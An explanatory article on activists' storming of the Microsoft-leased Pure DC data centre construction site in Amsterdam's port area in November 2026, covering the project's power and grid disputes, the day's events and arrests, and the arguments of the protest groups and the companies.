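# The storming of Microsoft's Amsterdam data centre construction site, November 2026

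## The site on the Plimsollweg and the parties to the dispute

On 6 November 2026 activists broke into a building site on the Plimsollweg, a street in Amsterdam's western port area, where a British developer is building a large data centre that Microsoft will rent. Police cleared the site and arrested 218 people, all of whom had been released by the following afternoon, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). The action drew attention abroad because it fell on the first of two days of protest against data centres in 15 European countries. *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (Corder and Naishadham, 2026) also reports the action alongside the American midterm elections earlier that week, in which Democrats who promised to clamp down on data centres won seats.

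### What a data centre does

A data centre is a building full of servers, computers that store files and run programs for people somewhere else. Card payments, hospital records, video calls and chatbots all depend on them. Dutch companies, public bodies, hospitals and schools run about 338 data centres for their own use, according to EenVandaag's *Protest tegen 'stroomslurpend' Microsoft-datacenter, maar kunnen we zonder?* (2026). About 200 others are commercial and sell or rent out their capacity.

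The industry measures data centres by power more than by floor space, because servers need a steady supply of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the building must remove. The usual unit is the megawatt (MW), which is a rate of electricity use, just as litres per minute is a rate of flow. An electric kettle draws about two kilowatts, so one megawatt can run about 500 kettles at once. Running them for a year takes 8,760 megawatt-hours.

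In ordinary use, a "hyperscale" data centre is a very large one that usually serves a single big cloud company, such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which rents out computing over the internet. The Amsterdam project fits that description well enough. Its developer claimed the largest standalone hyperscale lease of the year in Europe, according to ITPro's *Pure DC's announces 'Europe's largest standalone hyperscale data center lease' in Amsterdam*. Dutch planning rules define the word more narrowly, and the government holds that the project falls outside that definition, which is why the two sides can disagree about whether it is a hyperscale.

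### Three towers in the port

The developer, Pure Data Centres Group (Pure DC), calls the campus AMS01. Its project page, *Amsterdam Westpoort (AMS01)*, describes three 85-metre towers, each with 26 MW of data halls, for a total of 78 MW. The towers stand on 5.68 acres (about 2.3 hectares).

Most data centres are low and flat, but the developer is using towers here to fit 94,660 square metres of floor space (about 9.5 hectares) onto that small plot. The housing minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan, gave a much lower figure of 2.2 hectares for the built area in written answers to parliament in April 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026). That figure seems to include only the ground the towers cover.

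The power figures vary too, and again they measure different things:

- 78 MW is what the computers themselves can draw, or the "IT capacity", as NVM Business' *Hoe de Nederlandse AI-infrastructuur met vallen en opstaan vorm krijgt* makes clear.
- About 94 MW is what the whole campus would draw with every computer at full load, if it meets Pure DC's target for power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is a building's total electricity use divided by the use of its computers. The target is 1.2, and 78 times 1.2 is 93.6.
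- 99 MW is the size of the grid connection that the minister reported to parliament, at 33 MW per tower.
- 100 MVA, or megavolt-amperes, is the power that Pure DC says it has secured through the substation. Engineers use this unit to rate transformers, and for a load of this kind it comes out close to the same number of megawatts.

So a reader who finds 78 MW in one article and 100 MW in the next is reading about the same three towers.

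A substation lowers the voltage of grid electricity to a level that a building can use. The one on this site is privately owned, and it was finished and live before work on the data halls began. The campus still takes its power from the public 50-kilovolt grid, like any other large customer. Pure DC describes the connection as "firm", an industry term meaning that the network operator may not cut it back at busy hours.

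The Port of Amsterdam owns the land. *Pure Data Centres launches new Amsterdam data centre fully leased*, Pure DC's press release of December 2025, states that the company took the plot on a long leasehold from the port and will invest more than €1 billion. Pure DC promises over 1,000 jobs, which its lawyers, White & Case, describe as construction jobs, and about 80 permanent jobs once the campus is complete.

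Work on the data halls was due to start in January 2026, and Techzine's *Pure DC invests 1.2B to build Amsterdam's largest data center* gives 2028 as the expected completion date for the first phase. The activists who got in in November 2026 therefore found no servers. Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026) mentions scaffolding, a crane and concrete foundations.

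The campus is large by European standards, but not exceptionally so. Its 78 MW is about 7 per cent of the data centre capacity that came into service in continental Europe in 2025, which the property adviser Savills, cited by Techzine, put at 1,162 MW. It will be the largest data centre in Amsterdam by power, according to Stijn Grove, head of the Dutch Data Center Association, the sector's trade body.

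### Landlord, backers and tenant

The project began before Pure DC was involved. Clifford Chance (2021), a law firm that worked on the deal, announced in September 2021 that a fund of the French investment company Tikehau Capital was financing a 100 MVA data centre in Westpoort. Westpoort Datacenter B.V. was then to build and run it. Clifford Chance (2025) reported that Tikehau had sold the development to Pure DC by December 2025, and that a "global tech company" had signed a lease for all of it as part of the same transaction.

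Pure DC acquired a site with a history of permits and power contracts, and it had a tenant for the project's full capacity when it announced the project.

Pure DC now develops and owns the campus. Oaktree Capital Management, an American asset manager, finances the company, and the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui has provided a loan for the Amsterdam site and a site in Dublin. Microsoft is the sole tenant. In such leases the landlord usually supplies the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers and decides what runs on them. Pure DC has said only that the halls will be able to handle both AI and ordinary cloud work.

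For about six weeks the public did not know who the tenant was. In December 2025, ITPro asked who the "mystery customer" might be, and Techzine could narrow it down only to Amazon, Meta, Google or Microsoft. On 26 January 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that it was Microsoft. The company confirmed this to NRC, saying that it usually keeps quiet about commercial contracts but recognised the public interest in this one, according to ITdaily's *Microsoft is building three data centers in Amsterdam*.

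The name turned a local building project into a national issue within a day. On 27 January Pieter Grinwis, a member of parliament for the small Christian party ChristenUnie, asked Mona Keijzer, then housing minister, how three towers for an American company could go up while homes and businesses waited for electricity. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen Grinwis* records the exchange. Members from across the chamber joined in, and several were more worried about Dutch dependence on American technology firms than about the towers. Keijzer answered that the building permit dated from 2020, before the national restrictions.

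"Microsoft's data centre", the phrase in most of the news coverage, is therefore shorthand. ITdaily's headline even describes Microsoft as the builder. Microsoft does have its own Dutch data centres, but when it listed them in October 2025, it named only Middenmeer, a village in the north of the province of Noord-Holland (Microsoft, 2025). Techzine reports that Microsoft also leases much of the data centre capacity in Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport.

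The distinction matters because the protesters' complaints do not all concern the same company. Those about permits, land and the electricity connection concern Pure DC, the earlier owners and the authorities that dealt with them, while those about what the servers will do concern Microsoft.

### A well-connected city with a full grid

Amsterdam attracts data centres because many networks already meet there, and servers close to such a hub can respond to users with less delay. The city is home to AMS-IX, one of the world's most important internet exchanges, where separate networks pass traffic directly to one another. TeleGeography, a telecoms research firm, ranks Amsterdam second in the world for this kind of exchange, behind Frankfurt. Danny Mekic, a technology expert, told EenVandaag that the Netherlands also started early, has a lot of expertise, is well placed to serve the rest of Europe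 and is cheap to build in.

About 73 per cent of Dutch data centres are in the Amsterdam region, according to figures from Savills in NVM Business. In 2019 the city was the largest data centre hub in Europe. It has since dropped to third place, which Savills blames on a stop on new building. The current stop runs from 2025 until 2035, but the city granted six permits before it took effect, including one for the campus. Sites with both permits and power were rare in Amsterdam by then, which probably largely explains why a buyer and a tenant signed for this one together.

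Power is the scarcer of the two. Grid congestion means that the electricity network's cables and transformers have no spare capacity at the busiest hours, even if power stations and wind farms could produce more. The network operator then has to put new customers, and existing customers who want a heavier connection, on a waiting list. According to city government figures summarised by Techzine, 591 customers of the operator Liander in Amsterdam were on that list at about the time of the NRC report. The city expects the shortage to last at least another ten years. The shortage threatens to delay 30,000 homes, and it prevents the construction of fifty schools and daycare centres and the renovation of fifty more.

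The campus is not on the list. Boekholt-O'Sullivan told parliament that it had contracted its capacity before the operator declared congestion. The date of that contract is not public, and the minister assumed that it accompanied the 2019 permit application. The network operator and the customer make such contracts between themselves, so no public body decided that the campus should get capacity before housing. In April 2024, the Dutch regulator introduced an order of priority for scarce capacity, which includes housing but not commercial data centres. A developer who asked for 99 MW in Amsterdam today would therefore have to join the queue without priority.

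Boekholt-O'Sullivan said the campus would leave less room and electricity for housing, care and schools, because a project that takes up network capacity always affects others. In January, Keijzer had told a member of parliament that it was hard to say how many homes could not go ahead, because that depends on which homes, where they are, and what else the operators do to relieve the network. The figure of 30,000 homes is Amsterdam's whole shortage. Nobody in either exchange calculated how much of it is due to these three towers, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to Pure DC.

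### The parties

Members of Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") occupied the site. eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026) describes the group as a collective that campaigns for climate and justice. Fossielvrij ("Fossil-free"), a Dutch climate group, also took part in the demonstration, though accounts differ on whether its members went through the fence or stayed outside it. According to Gore-Langton's *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* (2026), Geef Tegengas organised the action and Extinction Rebellion, the international climate movement that uses civil disobedience, joined it. The date was set by a call for protests on 6 and 7 November from Stop Dirty Data Centres, a European coalition of campaign groups that wants a pause in the construction of large data centres.

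The Amsterdam police, with the riot officers of the Mobiele Eenheid (ME), cleared the site and arrested protesters on suspicion of *huisvredebreuk*, the Dutch offence of trespass in a home or enclosed premises. Femke Halsema, the mayor, is responsible for public order in the city and had prohibited the action, as Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026) reported at midday.

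The city government's position in the dispute is more awkward. An environmental agency granted the building permit in the city's name in 2020, but Alexander Scholtes, the alderman for digital affairs, told NVM Business that Amsterdam is unhappy with the campus. He called it a pity that the largest data centre is going to a single hyperscale company, and would like at least part of the capacity in the city's planned data centres to go to Dutch and European firms. Municipalities have no legal power to demand this, so he has been asking the industry to do it voluntarily.

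## What happened on 6 November 2026

Most accounts of the day go back to a few observers. ANP, the Dutch national news agency, had a reporter at the fence. Dagblad010, Hart van Nederland and Nieuws.nl (*Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum*, 2026) all ran ANP's copy, so the three count as a single source. The Amsterdam police gave their version in a statement, which ANP relayed at 18:44. The French agency AFP interviewed a spokesman for the activists, and eNCA carried its report. The American agency AP filed from The Hague and relied partly on local media.

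The agency reports do not give a time for the break-in. Most of the times below are when outlets published their reports, converted to Amsterdam time where necessary, so they show only that an event had happened by then.

### The tools and the first confrontation

According to the police, officers stopped a group of demonstrators on their way to the Plimsollweg, before anyone had reached the fence, because they were carrying equipment that included an angle grinder and climbing gear. The police said the group meant to use it to get onto the site. Officers told the group several times to hand it over. The police, quoted by Nieuws.nl, said this led to resistance and, as a result, confrontations.

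The next day, ANP also reported in Hart van Nederland that the group had been heading for the designated demonstration location. So there was a place set aside for protest on 6 November, even though the mayor had banned the action at the building site.

It is less clear what happened to the tools. ANP's summary of the police statement mentions the demand and the resistance but no seizure. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, which drew on a machine translation of a police Facebook post, reports that officers seized the tools and then let the group go on to protest peacefully. If that is right, either the police missed some equipment or other people brought their own, because ANP's reporter later saw a hole cut in the fence and activists with ladders. The police are the only source for the angle grinder and the climbing gear.

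The public broadcaster NOS also reported a confrontation that morning. According to Gore-Langton's summary, police surrounded the activists and then allowed the demonstration to continue, but he does not say where this happened. If it was on the road, it is probably the same encounter that the police described, since in the Tom's Hardware version they also let the group walk on. If it was on the building site, the police surrounded the occupiers and waited before clearing them. The second reading would help explain why the occupation lasted for hours with so many officers close by, but the summary does not confirm it.

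### At the fence

More than 100 activists gathered at the site and marched arm in arm before breaking in, according to the Irish Examiner's *Activists breach Microsoft data centre construction site as protests spread in Europe* (2026). By 12:17, ANP's reporter had seen people climb the fence and cut through it. Police and ME riot officers were already there in large numbers. They had stopped some demonstrators earlier but could not keep the crowd out.

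The ME used batons and pepper spray while people were climbing. According to ANP's reporter, the officers were trying to bring under control about thirty activists who were still outside the fence. Joop's *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray* relays a similar account from the news site NU.nl, in which a few dozen demonstrators tried to get onto the site and ran into ME officers, who used batons and pepper spray. The caption of an ANP photograph in Gore-Langton's article also mentions the spray.

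There is therefore good evidence that the police used both weapons, but much less about how hard they struck, whom they hit and what had happened just before. Anke Bakker, who leads the Partij voor de Dieren (Party for the Animals) on the city council, was at a support demonstration beside the site. Het Parool, quoted by Joop, reported in its live blog that she was shocked by stories of police violence during the storming. This makes her a witness only to what people were saying at the time. She planned to ask the Amnesty International observers present for their opinion, then raise the matter with Halsema in the council. ANP's reports mention no injuries to protesters or police.

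Police said that the demonstrators entered the site *met geweld*. Tom's Hardware translates this as "with violence", and its headline says the protest turned violent. But the Dutch phrase can also mean "by force", which fits cutting through a fence, as the demonstrators did, whether or not they hurt anyone. Stijn Grove of the Dutch Data Center Association also told EenVandaag that the day's actions were violent, but gave no example.

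There was some physical struggle. Police described resistance, and Corder and Naishadham reported for AP that some protesters clashed with officers. But neither ANP nor AP describes a specific attack on a person, and police named trespass as the offence when they announced the arrests.

### On the site

Once inside, activists climbed the scaffolding and a crane, where they hung a banner reading "down with datacentre, fuck AI". They sprayed slogans on the concrete foundations. AFP described anti-Microsoft messages on walls under construction, which may well be the same graffiti. AP also reported flares, and Gore-Langton reported Palestinian flags and people on the roof of the structure.

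One of the occupiers shouted over the fence, within earshot of EenVandaag, that AI makes people lazy and stupid. Nathan Timmer, the spokesman for Geef Tegengas, told the local broadcaster AT5 that the group was occupying the site to try to stop construction.

The police reported damage on the site and said that some of the people they arrested were carrying items that had "presumably" come from it, a qualification that retellings tend to omit. ANP's reports do not list the items or give a value for the damage. Its reporter saw the hole in the fence and the graffiti, but the police are the only source for any further damage and for the suspected theft.

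### The clearance

The occupation lasted roughly three hours or more. Activists were inside before 12:17, and *Demonstratie bij datacenter in aanbouw in Sloterdijk, terrein bezet* (van Harten, 2026), published by the local paper De Westkrant at 15:04, describes them as still holding the site. A Hart van Nederland report timestamped 15:18 describes the ME moving in, but the outlet updated it until 16:59, so some details may date from later in the afternoon.

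The police first told the occupiers over a megaphone to leave the site or go home, and warned that they might otherwise face arrest. The protesters chanted "Free, free Palestine" and "Stop het bombarderen" ("Stop the bombing"), and shouted that nobody should take away their right to speak. ME officers then pushed them back with shields. ANP's reporter does not mention batons or pepper spray at this stage, so the heavier force that witnesses described was used during the break-in.

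Police said some of the activists left voluntarily. Officers arrested those who ignored the orders and took them to the city's cell complex in three buses of the kind used for public transport. About fifty supporters from Fossielvrij stood outside the fence and called "You are not alone" to the people on the site.

Clearing the site took a good part of the afternoon. In the 17:12 version of their AP report, Corder and Naishadham wrote that police were escorting activists off the site and that some still remained. Nieuws.nl carried the first police estimate, 150 to 200 arrests, at 18:44. AP added the same range to its story that evening, as BNN Bloomberg's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026) shows. The final count of 218 arrests came the next day.

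### How many people took part

Published counts of protesters range from "dozens" to "several hundred", partly because they count different groups of people. In an extreme case, the headline of *Hundreds of Protestors Bust Into Construction Site to Stop Microsoft Data Center* (Wilkins, 2026) describes hundreds of people going through the fence, while the summary describes hundreds demonstrating outside.

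| Figure | Who gave it | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| "Dozens" | ANP's reporter at 12:17, in Dagblad010 | Activists on the site |
| About 30 | The same reporter | Activists held back outside the fence |
| More than 100 | Irish Examiner, 15:21 | Activists who gathered before the break-in |
| About 200 | The organisers, in van Harten, 15:04 | Apparently those on the site; police there thought it was fewer |
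| "Hundreds" | van Harten | Everyone demonstrating on the Plimsollweg |
| About 50 | ANP's reporter in the afternoon, in Hart van Nederland | Fossielvrij supporters outside the fence |
| "Several hundred" | AFP, in eNCA | Activists on the site |

The arrests are the best check on the size of the crowd, because they had to be counted. Police arrested 218 people at the site on suspicion of trespass, which suggests that they had been inside. Others had already left. Unless many of those arrested never got past the fence, more than 200 people must have been on the site at some point. If so, the organisers' figure was about right or a little low, and the officers who told De Westkrant that there were fewer underestimated the crowd.

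"Dozens" is too low for the whole day. It may have been accurate at midday if more people got in afterwards, or the reporter may have seen only part of a large site. The Dutch word, *tientallen*, literally means "tens" and has no clear upper limit. The police used it in the afternoon for the people refusing to leave, a few hours before they estimated the arrests at 150 to 200. EenVandaag was still reporting dozens of occupiers at 17:34.

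AFP reported "several hundred" occupiers, which would mean that many people left before the arrests, and no published count covers them. The figure more likely describes everyone who was there, including the supporters outside. Somewhat more than 200 people probably occupied the site, out of a crowd of perhaps 300 or more.

### Who went in, and whether work stopped

AFP reported that both Geef Tegengas and Fossielvrij entered the site. ANP's reporter identified the people inside as members of Geef Tegengas and saw the Fossielvrij group on the other side of the fence. ANP's account is stronger because its reporter was describing what those fifty people were doing and shouting at the time. AFP may have relied on the police statement, which named both groups as involved in the demonstration and then said that "the demonstrators" forced their way in, which could easily be read to mean that both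 groups entered. Still, ANP's account does not rule out that other Fossielvrij members were among the occupiers.

Gore-Langton gives a different account, calling the occupiers pro-Palestinian activists and writing that other groups turned up at Geef Tegengas's action and that some of them stormed the site. Timmer's interview with AT5 counts against reading this as outsiders taking over a climate protest, because he spoke for the occupation as Geef Tegengas's own. The flags and the chants about Palestine could also have come from Geef Tegengas, since Timmer himself brought up Gaza when he spoke to AFP. AP reported only that pro-Palestinian activists had joined the demonstrations, which is compatible with all of these accounts.

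The agencies also differ on whether the occupation stopped work that day. AFP reported that it did. ANP reported at midday that nobody was working on the site on Friday, but gave no reason. The builders may have had no shift planned, or they may have stayed away because they knew a protest was coming, and only in the second case could the organisers fairly take credit. ANP's more limited account is safer, because the published reports do not establish that the occupation was the reason nobody was working.

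### One break-in, not two

On Sunday 8 November, Tom's Hardware reported the arrests and described the protest as "a continuation of the action that started last Friday". Readers could easily take this to mean that activists broke in on Friday and again over the weekend, which is plausible because the European days of action continued into Saturday.

There was only one break-in that weekend, however. Tom's Hardware describes the same tools, forced entry, damage and suspected stolen items as the police statement that ANP had relayed on Friday evening. Its figure of 150 to 200 arrests was Friday's provisional estimate. By the time the article appeared, Hart van Nederland had published the final figure of 218 and dated all of those arrests to Friday. The police spokesperson who told ANP about the releases on Saturday mentioned no new arrests. Tom's Hardware most likely mistook the police post,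 which came out after the first reports of the break-in, for news of a second protest.

Activists had occupied the site once before, in June, when several dozen people entered and blockaded it, according to Dagblad010.

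## Who organised the action and what they argue

Geef Tegengas announced the action two and a half weeks in advance. Its call, which Krebbers (2026) reproduced in *6 november, Amsterdam* on the activist site Doorbraak, advertised a "mass action" in Amsterdam on 6 November and directed readers to a Telegram channel for updates. The police and Pure DC therefore had time to prepare, which would explain the large police presence at the fence and perhaps why no builders were working that Friday.

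### The groups at the site

Geef Tegengas campaigns against fossil fuels, militarisation and "extractivism", the large-scale removal of raw materials for the benefit of people elsewhere. It protests through disruption, as Turki (2026) reports in *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*. Its spokesman, Nathan Timmer, called it a small group in *Microsoft is actively enabling the oppression of Palestinians*, an undated interview with CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society organisations. If it is small, many of the roughly 200 people on the site had probably answered the open call without belonging to the group, which may be why reporters disagreed about who they were.

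Fossielvrij NL is larger and more conventional. Its *A people-powered movement breaking the power of the fossil fuel industry* describes hundreds of volunteers, a network of local and thematic groups, and a few paid staff. The organisation wants a fast transition to fully renewable energy, and one of its campaigns presses ING, the largest Dutch bank, to stop financing oil, coal and gas.

The two groups had worked together in March 2025, when they held a counter-summit in Amsterdam the day before Shell hosted a conference for the liquefied gas industry. Fossielvrij NL and Geef Tegengas' *Invitation* already linked energy with war, saying that this gas fuels war and genocide as well as climate destruction.

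Geef Tegengas and the wider campaign against data centres seem to have taken different roles on 6 November. In the Guardian's account, which Haász (2026) relayed in *Aktivisták hatoltak be a Microsoft épülő adatközpontjának területére Amszterdamban*, members of Geef Tegengas broke into the site while people from the wider campaign protested outside. This supports ANP's version of who entered the site over AFP's.

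Gore-Langton names Extinction Rebellion among the groups that joined but does not describe what its members did there. The ANP, AFP and AP reports do not mention the group.

News reports do not name an organisation behind the pro-Palestinian activists either, and there may not have been one separate from Geef Tegengas. Haász describes banners against Microsoft's services to the Israeli military and to ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, and Geef Tegengas named the same two customers in its statement that day. The group had also been campaigning about Gaza for more than a year.

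### Earlier actions

On Sunday 10 August 2025 (Common Dreams, 2025), members of Geef Tegengas occupied the roof of Microsoft's data centre near Middenmeer while others blocked access to the site (Arab News, *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use*, 2025). Journalists had just reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands.

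At Middenmeer, Geef Tegengas called on the data centre's employees to stop work until the Israeli intelligence data was removed from the servers. Timmer told CIVICUS that deleting the data was an achievable first step. Microsoft could have met that demand and kept the data centre. In Amsterdam, where there are no servers yet, the group wants to stop construction altogether.

ANP did not name the group behind the June 2026 occupation of the Amsterdam site. That August, *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (DutchNews, 2026), an article about another data centre, mentioned that Geef Tegengas and Extinction Rebellion had both demonstrated against the Microsoft project during the summer. The June occupation may have been one of those demonstrations, but the article does not report that Extinction Rebellion entered the site.

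### The coalition and the break-in

Stop Dirty Data Centres, a new coalition of more than 100 groups, set the date. Its supporters include the Irish conservation charity An Taisce; Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying in Brussels; and an anarcho-syndicalist union from Alcalá de Henares in Spain. British campaigners used the same name for protests in February 2026, according to Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres* (2026), but it is unclear whether the European coalition grew out of that campaign.

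The coalition demands an immediate moratorium on large data centres. Owen Espley, its coordinator, told Corder and Naishadham that elected leaders are "buying into the hype about AI" and that there is a gulf between them and the public.

Published figures for the size of the protest differ. Organisers told AP that groups in 15 countries would take part. Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site*, citing Reuters, gives 16 countries, and its headline mentions 85 actions. After the weekend, Turki counted only about a dozen actions in European cities. The figure of 85 is for planned events, which groups could register through an online form, so the total may have changed until the last moment. The headline was published on the first day and does not show that 85 protests took place.

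The other protests reporters described were much tamer than the one in Amsterdam. About a dozen people gathered outside a data centre on the edge of Berlin, and there were small demonstrations in the centre of Bristol, outside the parliament in Warsaw and on the main square in Zagreb.

The coalition does not appear to have publicly endorsed or condemned the break-in. Before the weekend, it had invited people to use their democratic rights to speak, assemble and protest, and promised "a wide range of creative actions". In that invitation, it neither asked people to enter a building site nor ruled it out. Espley's published comment to AP was about public opinion on AI and did not mention the occupation. However, the photograph above Turki's article, which shows protesters climbing onto the roof of the unfinished building, is credited to Stop Dirty Data Centres. The coalition most likely supplied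 the picture to the press, which would mean that it was at least willing to publicise the occupation as part of its campaign.

Geef Tegengas also kept some distance from the coalition. AFP described the occupation as a response to the coalition's call, and the shared date is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the text that Krebbers reproduced mentions neither the coalition nor a moratorium. According to Haász, The Guardian judged the occupation to be partly separate from the campaign, which seems about right.

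### The case against the campus

Timmer told AFP that "so many struggles" come together in this data centre. The activists mainly object that a city short of electricity is giving a large share of it to a foreign company, for purposes that residents did not choose and that may harm other people.

In its October call, Geef Tegengas claimed that the campus would use as much electricity as all the households in Amsterdam and would delay building 30,000 homes. The figure of 30,000 is for the whole city's shortage, but the argument doesn't depend on either number, because the housing minister accepted that the campus leaves less electricity for others. One demonstrator told EenVandaag that people with little money would go without power because Microsoft "needs" AI.

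**Water and secrecy.** Timmer told AFP that the campus would use "a ridiculous amount of water", but gave no figure. Another demonstrator complained to EenVandaag that nobody can find out exactly how much energy and water such a data centre uses, and that people need to know this to make a good decision. Some protesters carried signs reading "Right to Know!". This argument is about who gets to see the figures, so it would hold even if the campus used little water.

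In a statement that Joop published, Geef Tegengas argued that the internet already depends on a handful of companies, naming Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It said these companies hold people's data, influence what information people see, and could "pull the plug" whenever that brought them money or power. In the group's view, new data centres extend that control, and it is misleading to defend them by pointing to email and hospitals.

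Many people who want more data centres share this worry. Rick Pijpers, who speaks for a Dutch cooperative of data centre companies, complained in W.Media's *Microsoft's upcoming data center in Amsterdam raises power and land use concerns* that American firms are taking everything and leaving hardly any grid capacity for local ones. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki that Europe needs data centres to keep its sovereignty, but should first decide what it wants to use AI for. Dependence on Microsoft is therefore a good reason to want a different tenant but a weaker reason to want no building, since Europeans cannot move away from American clouds without servers of their own.

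Geef Tegengas says that Microsoft hosts data for ICE and the Israeli military, and Timmer told AFP that the campus would "facilitate AI warfare" and what he called the genocide in Gaza. The reporting on Israeli data concerned servers already running elsewhere, so the claim about the Amsterdam campus is a prediction. The activists presumably reason that a company that has served such customers from one Dutch site could do so from another.

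Timmer said of the campus that "nobody needs it" and predicted that it would produce only "AI slop" (worthless machine-made text and images), warfare, surveillance and genocide. Taken literally, the claim that nobody needs it is the weakest of the arguments. Technology expert Danny Mekic told EenVandaag that Dutch people like to send messages, post on social media and use AI, all of which require data centres.

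Mekic also gave the activists a better version of the argument, which is that building more data centres makes the services cheaper, so more people use them. Today's demand therefore does not prove that people needed the buildings before they were built. Mekic's own suggestion was to make electricity more expensive for large users.

Max Schulze, the director of the digital rights group Leitmotiv and one of the coalition's organisers, told Turki that only about 30 per cent of Dutch data centre capacity is in use, "so why build more?" If the figure is right, it is a serious challenge to the industry, but it does not fully settle whether new data centres are needed. Operators keep some capacity spare for peaks and failures, and a customer that wants 78 MW in one place may not be able to use space spread over many buildings.

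The October call also objects to "blood minerals", which workers in poorer countries mine under terrible conditions for use in electronics. This objection would apply equally to a data centre in any other city.

### Where the groups differ

The coalition makes most of these arguments too, citing housing, energy bills, water, the political power of technology companies, surveillance, military use and mining on its website. It adds several that are not in Geef Tegengas's call or statement: noise and air pollution for neighbours, public subsidies that create few jobs, jobs lost to AI, and harm to young people's mental health. Fossielvrij's main interest is presumably energy, since the coalition also argues that data centres prolong Europe's dependence on fossil fuels.

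Geef Tegengas differs from the coalition mainly in focusing on Microsoft's customers. The coalition writes about warfare and surveillance in general terms, and its list of reasons does not mention Israel or ICE. Someone could accept the whole list without having an opinion on Gaza, which probably helps keep the coalition's more than 100 groups together.

The coalition and Geef Tegengas also want different outcomes. The coalition wants a moratorium, with elected leaders pausing construction until the public has decided democratically what is needed. *Action Against Data Centers Goes Europe-Wide This Weekend* (Turki, 2026) describes a moratorium as a legally authorised pause that can last for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Geef Tegengas opposes all data centres, and its call ends with "No data centre in Amsterdam! No data centre anywhere!" Some of the coalition's organisers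 also oppose any further building.

The case for a pause is largely about speed. The European Commission wants to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity by 2030–2032. Godfrey (2026) asks what the rush is in the headline of an article in the campaign newsletter *Stop Dirty Data Centres*. A pause need not become a permanent ban. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022 under more selective conditions.

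Amsterdam's own stop on new data centres did not affect the campus, because it exempted projects that already had permits. A European moratorium with the same exemption would not stop the three towers either. To stop them, it would have to halt construction that a public authority has already approved, which could be expensive. The city says it would face legal action and penalties if it withdrew the permit for a data centre that the American company Equinix plans in Amsterdam-Zuidoost, according to DutchNews.

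### Why occupy a building site

Timmer defended direct action most fully in the interview with CIVICUS about Middenmeer and Gaza. He accepted that Geef Tegengas could not defeat Microsoft alone. He said others were organising inside the company, boycotting it or educating the public, while his group's role was to be the "radical flank" and make it impossible for Microsoft to carry on as usual. The term comes from the study of social movements and means a movement's more confrontational wing. Such a wing can help moderates by making their demands look reasonable, but it can also put off potential supporters.

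Timmer's second argument was that when institutions do not act on clear human rights violations, civil society has the right and the responsibility to step in, even if activists face legal consequences. He added that the world may have only a decade to turn the climate crisis around, which leaves little time for slower methods.

The history of the Amsterdam project gives this argument some support that Timmer did not mention. The public learned who the tenant was more than five years after the city issued the building permit, so nobody could have objected to Microsoft in particular while the city was considering the permit. Voters could not easily have reversed the decision later either, because the city has no legal power to choose the tenant.

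Stijn Grove, head of the data centre trade body, told EenVandaag that the industry is willing to talk, but on the basis of facts and with "democratic awareness". He called the occupation unacceptable. Haász reports that one police officer was slightly hurt and that demonstrators on both sides of the fence accused the police of violence.

Many people objected to the project lawfully. Early in 2026, six organisations, including Article 19 Europe and Bits of Freedom, demanded clarity from Amsterdam about the project, according to W.Media. Two of the six, Leitmotiv and the critical infrastructure lab, are also involved in Stop Dirty Data Centres, so the coalition was using lawful routes too. Members of the provincial council submitted questions, and Pieter Grinwis complained in parliament that a "trick" had split the project into three, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. On the day of the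 action, the authorities had set aside a place to demonstrate.

None of this stopped the building work. The province replied that the three data centres do not legally count as a hyperscale facility, according to DutchNews' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026), and the minister said the permit predated the national restrictions. Activists can cite these answers as examples of the institutional failure Timmer described. Their opponents can respond that officials heard the objections and rejected them for legal reasons, and that this rejection did not give anyone the right to cut through a fence.

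Timmer did not answer this directly in his published comments on 6 November, saying only that the group did not want the campus built and would keep protesting until construction stopped. His earlier argument is not a full answer either, because it concerned human rights violations, and a dispute over who gets scarce electricity is a more ordinary political question. He had also told CIVICUS that everything the group had done until then fell within Dutch protest rights, but that is much harder to argue for an action that the mayor had prohibited and that ended in 218 arrests for trespass.

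Ordinary politics has also achieved more against data centres than Timmer's argument suggests. The city government imposed Amsterdam's ten-year stop. In the United States, local opposition has blocked or delayed projects worth more than $300 billion since the start of 2025, according to figures Turki cites from the research project Data Center Watch. But such methods work best before a developer has its permits. The project Geef Tegengas was trying to stop had had a permit for six years, so lawful methods offered much less chance of stopping it.

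## What Microsoft and Pure DC answer

Both companies responded briefly on the day of the occupation. A Microsoft spokesperson told Corder and Naishadham that the company understood people feel strongly about the project and respected their right to say so peacefully, but did not condone "any actions that are unlawful or that put people's safety at risk". Microsoft gave the broadcaster NOS almost the same statement, which Gore-Langton quotes. Pure DC asked the people on the site to "leave safely and engage with us in dialogue" about the development and their concerns, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.

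Neither company replied to the accusations about electricity, Israel or ICE, and neither appears to have published a fuller answer in the weeks since. Pure DC offered to talk, and it can discuss the building, the cooling and the jobs, but Microsoft decides what runs on the servers. Geef Tegengas wants no data centre anywhere, so a developer has little to negotiate with the group.

ServerNews' *Более сотни протестующих проникли на стройплощадку ЦОД Microsoft в Амстердаме* (2026), a later Russian summary of an article in the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, appears to attribute a statement about strong emotions and unlawful acts to Pure DC. The wording is so close to Microsoft's that ServerNews probably confused the two companies.

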